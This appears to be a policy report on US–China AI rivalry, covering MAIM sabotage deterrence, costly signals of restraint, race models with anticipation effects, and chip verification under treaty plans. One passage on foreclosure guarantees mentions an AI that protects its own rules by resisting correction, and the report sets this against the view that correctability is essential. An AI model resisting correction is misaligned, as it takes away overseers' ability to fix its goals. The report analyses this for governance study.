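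These examples show that vague threats can work, but they involve acts that everyone already regards as hostile. Companies build larger AI systems mainly to sell them. A vague threat against "destabilising" AI would apply to much ordinary business, and companies would have trouble knowing which part to stop.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A threat deters only if ignoring it is worse than giving in. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that MAIM may fail this test. A state that gives in loses its superintelligence project, which is also what it would lose if it defied the threat and was sabotaged, so it has little reason not to try.

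Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten. If the saboteurs destroy the project and do no other harm, racing is worth 10 on average, so the state races. It stops only if failure would leave it more than about 11 worse off than stopping, so milder sabotage deters less. Losing the money already spent on data centres covers some of that 11. For the rest, the saboteur would have to threaten other things the state values, which means escalating towards war.

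Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state that nothing could deter. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. It might also avoid the development methods most likely to provoke sabotage. And if it rejected inspections and kept hardening its sites after several warnings, other governments would at least know that it would not be deterred. These points are plausible, but they support the claim that sabotage could slow a rival down, which is more modest than the original claim that no power would dare attempt a monopoly.

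The threat could also weaken over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, only missile strikes will remain. States can sabotage projects without missiles because security at most AI companies is poor, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves called it "remarkably lax" in September 2025. The usual advice is to fix this quickly, before someone steals the models, but Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that states can keep watching each other and can sabotage without bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly that, with enough security to stop well-funded terrorists but not the most capable governments.

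Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if America alone gets superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

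In Delaney's estimate, the other 75% includes a 28% chance that China sees the danger but doesn't act effectively on it, and a 17% chance that China does act and the United States refuses to back down. The second outcome seems the most likely to start a war. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them would change the totals a lot, but they are a reason to doubt that governments can count on MAIM.

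There is little evidence on how China sees the matter. In February 2026 Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect China to fall suddenly and badly behind. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that by September China's state security minister was writing that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Worrying about hacked infrastructure is very different from expecting subjugation, but it suggests that Chinese officials are paying more attention to the threat.

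### A path to agreement or a longer wait

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope states will get tired of living with the risk of sabotage and accept inspections to reduce it. Gradually, verification would replace espionage, and an off switch that several states control together would replace sabotage by one state. Growing wealth from ordinary AI would improve relations. Eventually the powers could attempt a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits. Although they call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", it would end in something close to central governance.

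Hendrycks and Khoja make a good point in favour of this route. States won't hurry to let inspectors in without a strong reason, such as fear of sabotage. Wary governments would also be unlikely to join a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. MAIM would let them do both before anyone had signed an agreement.

But an agreement that would benefit everyone may still not happen. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China, starting with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both economies grow fastest if both governments cooperate, yet the two end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play can make cooperation possible, because each side can punish a betrayal in the next round if it finds out about it.

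This is why Delaney thinks the standoff's stability depends crucially on verification. Without it, each government suspects the other of preparing a secret breakout and feels pressure to try one first. Sabotage may also make verification harder to arrange. A government that has spent years tampering with its rival's data centres will struggle to persuade that rival to admit its inspectors, because they would learn a good deal that could guide further sabotage.

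Waiting is also risky, because the cumulative chance of a mistaken attack grows for as long as the standoff lasts. If the chance were 2% a year, it would come to about 18% over ten years. The standoff may also become harder to maintain, since Hendrycks and colleagues allow that AI development could one day need fewer chips and less centralisation, making it harder to monitor. On balance, MAIM looks like a way to gain time. If governments use that time to build verification that both sides trust, it could lead to an agreement. Otherwise it prolongs the standoff while AI development becomes harder to monitor and the powers accumulate more grievances.

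### Promised restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make its rivals less afraid of it. They define "trampling" as using an AI-based decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and restraint as deciding not to trample anyone even after gaining the power to do it easily. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be terrible for it even if it won. They claim only that restraint is plausible enough to compare with other ways of preventing such a war, not that it is the best one.

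Announcing good intentions achieves little, because a government planning to mistreat its rivals would make the same announcement. Scholars of international relations therefore study *costly signals*, which are more informative because they impose a cost on the sender. Patell and Guest describe four kinds of cost. The examples in the table's first two rows come from states signalling that they are willing to fight.

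| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Cheaper to keep its word? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | No | Building a military base to defend an ally |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | No | Maintaining that base |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Reducible | Now, with the cost recovered if it keeps its word | Yes | Assets that a third party holds as security |

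Sunk costs cannot prove a leader's sincerity here. Suppose that a war now would leave the leader worse off by 20, and that an aggressive leader would gain 100 from trampling its rival later. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120 because it also wants to keep its chance of the 100. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival cannot use it to tell which kind of leader it faces. Installment costs have the same problem.

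Tying hands and reducible costs instead change what the leader will want to do later. If it would lose at least 100 by breaking its word, even an aggressive leader has no reason to trample anyone. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, the rival still can't tell the two kinds of leader apart, but it no longer needs to.

### Why promises about power are hard to keep

It is very hard to find a penalty that would still matter to a dominant state. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. Governments usually keep their promises partly because they will need other governments later. A state that can impose its will on everyone needs them much less, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Financial penalties would also deter it less, since a sum that would be ruinous today might be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. This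 is the same commitment problem, but now the stronger side is trying to solve it. Patell and Guest suggest pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the sum pledged as the economy grows.

Intentions can also change, which they call the *type shift* problem. Officials may make a sincere promise and then lose an election, or overwhelming power may change what they want. In their model, a rival that would lose 100 if trampled and 20 in a war now will attack once it thinks the chance of such a change is above 20%. If that chance grows by 5% a year, it passes the limit in the fifth year. If the rival would lose 50 in a war instead, it will tolerate a chance of up to 50%.

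All this assumes the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the leader will become dominant. A real government would doubt whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use it against them. Suppose that China gives each of the first two a 50% chance, and so sees a 25% chance of American dominance. If the stakes are the same as before, China would have reason to attack only if it thought a dominant United States was more than 80% likely to use its advantage against China. Fairly modest measures by the United States might bring that estimate below 80%. China may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

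Hendrycks and Khoja say flatly that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. Much of the disagreement comes from how sure each pair expects the rival to be. Delaney gives another reason for hope. He distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that lets the winner lose almost nothing, and points out that a state with only the first kind might still leave its rival alone, to keep the gains from trade or to avoid losing cities to a few surviving missiles.

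But doubt shrinks as the leader gets closer to dominance. Once China is convinced that a decisive advantage is possible, the 80% limit falls to 40%. Once it is also convinced that the United States will get one, the limit returns to 20%. A promise that is enough in the early years of the interval may therefore become inadequate just when an attack is most tempting, so it would make sense to use those early years to put stronger measures in place.

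### What restraint could look like

Patell and Guest start with measures that need no new technology. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI models should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Because intentions can change, regular diplomacy would also help by giving the rival new evidence about the current leaders at each meeting.

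A bill introduced in 2014, which never became law, would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end much sooner, so the bill might not have covered it. These measures can also backfire, because rivals may take new rules about AI-derived weapons as a sign that the weapons are nearly ready.

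*Foreclosure guarantees* go further by trying to make trampling impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them whoever gives the order. If rivals could be certain of this, American intentions would no longer matter to them. But they have several reasons for doubt. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check the systems they know about and also make sure that no secret ones exist. A system that never works on weapons could still make scientific discoveries that others turn into weapons, and it could help build a successor without the guarantee. An AI that protected its own rules through every later generation would solve this last problem, but only by resisting correction, and many safety researchers consider the ability to correct an AI's goals essential.

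Patell and Guest also sketch three devices that they admit are speculative:

- *Escrow.* The United States keeps a large number of its chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If it tramples anyone, the host seizes or destroys them. A dominant America might simply take them back, though it would have to attack the host and its main victim at the same time.
- *Active shields.* These weapons can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal to reassure anyone, and each side would have an incentive to argue for firing conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.
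- *Automatic degradation.* Important assets lock or destroy themselves if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mild version of this, in which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous.

The United States seems very unlikely to accept any of these today, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. A government would have to take the risk of preventive war much more seriously before it gave up that much control over its own forces.

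### Resilience as an alternative

In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, which avoids both threats and promises of this kind. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would prepare to counter new weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It also aims to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

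Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", also centres on resilience, and adds better intelligence on rival programmes and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, which is the opposite of what MAIM proposes. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, so that there would be no single moment when anyone could take total control.

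Roughly, a follower has reason to attack if the chance that the leader becomes dominant, times the chance that it abuses its dominance, times the harm this would do, exceeds the harm from a war. The proposals address different parts of this calculation. MAIM tries to reduce the chance of dominance, while restraint reduces the chance of abuse and resilience reduces the harm abuse would do. Resilience also makes an attack on the leader's data centres less likely to succeed.

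American resilience, however, does not reduce the harm China fears from an American breakthrough. For that, China would need its own resilience, including a nuclear deterrent it trusts. If American planners took this reasoning seriously, they would have to welcome some Chinese defences they would normally try to defeat.

MAIM and resilience are hard to combine, because MAIM needs data centres to stay exposed and the RAND proposals would protect them. To someone who believes in MAIM, a state that hardens its data centres looks like it is preparing to seize a monopoly. Restraint is easier to combine with either. Threats partly depend on restraint, since a government has little reason to give up its project if it expects sabotage or domination anyway. Delaney similarly argues that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but might get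 a deal if it offered a mutual slowdown.

The choice between them depends mainly on how quickly power could shift. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, resilience and modest promises may be enough, and a standing threat of sabotage adds a risk of war over ambiguous evidence. If an intelligence recursion could give one state a decisive advantage within a year, defences might not keep up, and no promise that states are likely to make would be strong enough. Sabotage would then be more tempting despite its dangers. With the leading Chinese models only some months behind the American ones, it seems better to plan for gradual progress, though that could change quickly.

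Promises and resilience do much less for a government whose main fear is that the leader will lose control of its AI. The leader can't promise that a system it doesn't control will behave well, and it is unclear what defences would work against such a system. MAIM at least gives other states a way to interfere, and the most reckless forms of AI research count as grounds for doing so. The Rideout strategy doesn't limit the pace of development, so companies and governments would still have whatever reasons they now have to hurry.

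## Speeding up before the rules arrive

The prospect of central control can give companies and governments new reasons to hurry. Suppose governments announce a treaty that will ban very large training runs starting in two years. A company that had planned such a run for the third year now has a reason to do it before the ban begins. Economists call this an anticipation effect, and it adds to the ordinary race for customers and military power.

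One reason to speed up is bargaining power, since whoever has the strongest AI when talks begin can expect more votes, a larger share of the permitted compute, or the right to host a joint project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises an extreme version of this thinking, in which a state delays regulation until it has an unassailable lead. That plan works only if speeding up produces a lasting lead, safety rules would slow development enough to matter, and being first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it. With Chinese developers close behind, a lasting American lead looks doubtful.

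Developers may also hurry to finish a system in the hope that new rules will exempt it. Lawmakers often exempt what already exists, because its owners relied on the old rules and would fight the new ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty may have to do the same. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that once someone had built a dangerous model, nobody could verify its deletion. A developer could therefore expect to keep a finished model even if a treaty banned it.

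Rules that restrict an input, such as chips, encourage buyers to stock up before the rules take effect. Chips bought early keep working for years afterwards, and their owners might hide them from inspectors.

### A model of the race

Developers have a reason to skimp on safety even when nobody expects new rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

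A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The higher the maximum skill level μ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

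Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

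s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1, where dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
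| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so with full enmity a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other numbers. With two teams, full enmity and μ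 = 2, the chance of disaster is 0% when teams know nothing, 33% when they know only their own capability, and 42% when they know everyone's.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single round and a single prize, and every team in it knows exactly how much danger it creates.

### When the winner writes the rules

The model doesn't include a treaty or regulator, but its payoffs can represent one. When the two teams have an enmity of 0.5, winning is worth 1 and coming second is worth 0.5. If the winner will also write the rules for everyone, and this adds 0.2 to its payoff and takes 0.2 from the loser's, the winner gets 1.2 and the loser gets 0.3. The loser's payoff is then a quarter of the winner's, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.75. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if neither team knows either team's capability, and from 42% to 56% if both teams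 know both capabilities.

Expecting central control speeds up the race when the terms depend on who is ahead, but can slow it down when they protect whoever comes second. If the rules raised the loser's guaranteed payoff from 0.5 to 0.7 and left the winner's at 1, the chance of disaster with full information would fall from 42% to 27%.

A company that expects to lose everything under the new rules may be especially reckless. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a "nothing left to lose" effect in a model of competing firms. Firms race for longer when they already face a severe danger that would continue even if they stopped, because they have little future left to protect. A developer that expects a new authority to close it down is in a similar position, though the threat comes from regulation.

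Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the haste comes from the prize. In the paper's scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

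In the model, labs at racing speed refuse to wait one more month, even though the delay would reduce their cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the harm it does to the others would explain refusing a reduction of at most 0.0075. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for the rest. But Gan set the strength of that competition so that the labs would choose the assumed speed, and took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The calculation shows how large the effect of commercial leadership would have to be if those assumptions were right. It leaves out the right to write the rules, which would make winning the race even more valuable.

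In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep much the same payoffs for two competing states but add luck. If their scores are k1 and k2, the first state wins with probability

exp(m × k1)/(exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's *decisiveness*. A score lead of 0.1 gives the state ahead a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then brings a large gain in the chance of winning.

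A deadline can make a race more decisive. If a treaty allocated permanent voting rights based on the AI each state had on the day it was signed, even a slight lead on that day would matter a lot. The same lead would matter much less in a race with no deadline, where the follower could catch up the next year.

Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. This complicates the usual advice to make AI programmes more transparent before an agreement. If the parties must declare their capabilities shortly before their rights are fixed, the declarations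 could lead them to race harder in the time left.

Two Cold War cases illustrate the model. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. The Soviet Union only boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The cases fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

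Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a related conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, a state that is behind cuts corners when it is highly hostile to the leader and fairly close to it in capability, but waits when hostility is moderate or it has little chance. There is also some experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development. Individual appetite for risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed.

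### How people have reacted to other rules

In 2008, the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave the best-known account of anticipation effects. He argued that owners of coal, oil and gas who expect climate policy to shrink their future sales will sell more now. Emissions then rise before the policy takes effect, which he called the "green paradox".

The effect has been weak in real markets. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress approved in 1990 and which began to limit power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995. Between those years, coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and some evidence suggested that plants burned more coal. But plants did not switch to dirtier, high-sulphur coal, and the researchers concluded that market conditions and other regulations had prevented a green paradox.

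Derek Lemoine (2017) found a clearer case in a US climate bill that never became law. Coal futures rose when the Senate's effort collapsed in April 2010, which suggests that traders had been expecting restrictions. He estimated that the prospect of the bill had already added more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. That is only about 0.2% of annual US emissions, but because the bill failed, the later cuts it would have required never followed.

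Landowners reacted more strongly to the US Endangered Species Act, which can restrict logging where protected animals live. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Owners whose plots were close to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, before the birds could move in and trigger the restrictions. Coal producers may have reacted less strongly because they had to find buyers for any extra coal, while these landowners could easily act early.

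Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI because the actors were rival governments. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October. The Arms Control Association counts 55 tests by the three nuclear powers in 1957 and 116 in 1958.

None of the three countries tested nuclear weapons in 1959 or 1960. Even with the surge, they carried out 116 tests from 1958 to 1960, compared with 165 at the 1957 rate, so the rush cancelled only part of the benefit of the pause. An AI rush could be worse, because one badly built system might do permanent damage before the rules took effect.

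The record before the 1963 test ban is harder to interpret. Countries carried out 178 nuclear tests in 1962, the most in any year, while diplomats were negotiating a ban. But the Soviet Union had ended the testing moratorium in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States was responding. In 1963 the total fell to 50, with no Soviet tests. The treaty also left underground testing legal, so countries had less reason to rush their tests before it took effect. The end of the moratorium explains the 1962 peak better than the coming ban does.

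### Chips and export controls

The best-documented rush in AI has been to buy chips. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 chips due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. The United States restricted exports of the A800 in October. In early 2025, according to *The Information*, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in three months, and in April the United States began to require export licences for those too.

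The buyers correctly expected restrictions, but they also wanted chips because demand for AI was booming. Nobody knows how much they would have bought without the threat of controls. Stockpiling is hard to detect in total spending for the same reason. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Fear of future rules could have contributed, but commercial competition is enough to explain the agreements.

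These controls were also imposed by one state on a rival, so a treaty might produce a different reaction. If it limited every party's chips equally, a state would have less need to protect itself against being cut off, but it could still gain by entering the treaty with more chips than its rivals.

In November 2026 the United States went further and restricted China's remote access to advanced compute (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Customers can't store rented computing time for later, so such a rule gives them less reason to hoard than a ban on chip sales does. It can still encourage them to start a training run sooner.

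China's own export proposal handles the waiting period differently. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft list that would ban or restrict exports of 40 more technologies. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The public could comment until 15 November. Such a gap would normally encourage companies to export as much as they could before the final list, but *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until that list takes effect. A consultant quoted in *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) said that the registration requirement applies immediately, even to exports already under way.

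Registration makes a rush visible but may not stop it. Within a week of the proposal, a state-affiliated account posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly and license them overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Companies also had some warning. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing restrictions since June in closed-door talks that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

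*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A company that feared restrictions on a new model might therefore publish it early. There is no good evidence that any company has done so, and the draft limits only what leaves China, so it gives nobody a direct reason to build AI faster.

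### Rules that leave less to gain by hurrying

An early cut-off date removes much of the reward for speeding up. If a treaty exempts existing models, it can exempt only those finished before the talks became public. If it divides compute among the parties, it can base the shares on what each had a year earlier. Speeding up during the negotiations would then bring no advantage under the treaty. However, the parties would have to agree on old records, and some would have started speeding up before the talks were officially announced.

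Short notice also leaves less time to speed up. The American chip export rules of October 2023 were due to take effect after about a month, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied at once, which put orders for 2024 in doubt. A single government can act this quickly, but a treaty between rivals takes months or years to negotiate in public, so it needs an interim freeze on the largest training runs during the talks. Chips would keep accumulating unless the freeze covered them too.

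A freeze does little good unless it binds everyone. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the possible reduction in risk depends on a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but it is no substitute for a common rule because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

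Refusing to exempt existing systems is the strictest option. A developer has little reason to rush out a model that it must switch off when the treaty starts, but an owner could keep a secret copy. Rules on use would be easier to enforce than rules on possession, because serving millions of customers takes large data centres that inspectors can find. Such rules would remove most of the commercial reward for finishing early, but a military or research group could still benefit greatly from a hidden copy.

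All of these measures take something from whoever is ahead, so the leader may refuse to sign. Exempting its existing models might persuade it, but would also encourage everyone to build more models before the rules take effect. Negotiators could avoid this by exempting only models built before a date that has already passed.

The size of any rush is uncertain. Nobody has measured whether developers train models sooner because they expect central control, and until recently few had much reason to expect it. The chip orders do show that companies prepare for restrictions they consider likely. If governments announced serious treaty talks, researchers could check whether developers then moved planned training runs to earlier dates, but only if developers had disclosed those plans beforehand.

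## Starting inspections while rivals still compete

A treaty restrains rivals only if each can check that the others are complying. Nobody can do this on the first day, because there is no complete list of chips and engineers still have to build the monitoring equipment. Each government also has to admit inspectors from a country it may have been planning to sabotage. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) and MIRI's draft agreement (November 2025) both describe this stage in detail.

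### What the two plans would do

Plan A is a story in which the United States makes only good decisions while every other country pursues its own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the US government that the situation is out of control, but the United States can't slow down alone without letting China overtake it. China accepts a deal partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

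The deal comes in 2029 and starts with a halt to large-scale AI research, which lasts about six months according to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario. In the early 2030s companies train new models again, but only in monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. They then spend about five years using these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, before anyone builds superintelligence in 2040.

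*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that each country could keep its own regulator, with no world regulator above them. Because the regulators could see each other's rules and research, they could negotiate until the rules matched.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the full agreement in stages. They want nearly every country to join, because if only the United States and China took part, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

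| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Supervised progress, with superintelligence in 2040 | A halt until superintelligence can be built safely |
| Frontier training | Allowed under a rising ceiling until about 2035 | Banned above 10^24 operations |
| AI research | Nearly all of it public | The most dangerous kinds illegal |
| Who makes the rules | National regulators, with mutual inspection | A council led by the United States and China |
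| Costs its authors admit | Algorithms reach secret projects, and extra chips make a collapse more dangerous | Lost benefits from AI, a lost American lead, leaked secrets, costs to industry, some authoritarian risk |

Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, so the only acceptable course is to stop before anyone builds it. The AI Futures Project doubts that any deal will last, and wants to use the time to build AI that can help with alignment. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes the project's advice to choose a halt over Plan A if the deal looks stable and more capable AI wouldn't do much for safety.

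Both plans assume that frontier AI will continue to need thousands of specialised chips, which makes large projects visible. Either plan could be enforced only for as long as that remains true.

### Declaring chips and finding the rest

Governments would begin by telling each other where their AI data centres are. Declaring the largest commercial sites would reveal little, since satellites can already see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that companies' statements about their sites didn't always match satellite images. Declarations therefore need checking even when nobody intends to cheat. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

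Inspections could begin at once. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Checking a chip's location remotely would be less intrusive but would need better security on the chips. Countries would find it hardest to declare the chips that their armies and intelligence agencies use, because a rival doesn't already know about all of them and would learn something about military plans by seeing them. But if the agreement left out military and intelligence sites, each side would suspect the other of moving its most dangerous work there.

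Governments would have to trace chips that nobody declares. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, would lead to most of the others. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine such records with power consumption data, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to control, because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

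If the world had 200 million advanced AI chips, finding 98.5% of them would still leave 3 million unaccounted for. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that one country could deliberately divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it wanted to avoid leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate for a competent Chinese project is about 0.5%, or a million chips in this example. These are the team's own estimates, and its members disagreed about them.

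The percentage of chips that inspectors have to find also rises as the world builds more. If the total grew tenfold to 2 billion, they would have to account for 99.85% to keep the unknown remainder at 3 million. This is a particular problem for Plan A, which encourages building new data centres.

Tracing AI chips affects many owners outside the rivalry, such as universities, small cloud companies and buyers in other countries. It shouldn't affect people with ordinary phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do secretly.

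Honest mistakes may cause more trouble at this stage than deliberate cheating. A company that has resold a batch of chips and lost the paperwork looks much like a company that is hiding them. Inspectors will find hundreds of such discrepancies in the first months, when the two governments have no experience resolving them together. A short amnesty for anyone who corrects a declaration would probably help, because people who find errors would otherwise have a reason to hide them.

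### Moving chips and installing monitors

Under Plan A, both countries then move almost all their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors can inspect them. Companies would lose computing time during the move and some control over their property afterwards. A government that moved its chips first would also give its rival a better view of its compute while the rival's chips were still scattered.

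Moving the chips in small batches reduces that danger. If each country moves a tenth of its chips at a time and waits for the other to do the same, the shares they have exposed never differ by more than ten percentage points. But the countries would have to agree on whether to match percentages or numbers of chips. Suppose the United States has 10 million chips and China has 1 million. Moving equal percentages would preserve the American advantage outside the licensed sites until the end, while moving equal numbers would leave China with no chips outside once each country had moved a million.

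Once chips are in place, inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for, starting with whether they are training a new model or running a finished one, which is called inference. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses devices called network taps to record data passing between machines. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the operator keeps these records and gives inspectors only a coded fingerprint of each, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record later. The inspectors then pick records at random, and the operator has to enter those into a sealed system that checks them and releases only the result, so customers' data and business secrets stay inside.

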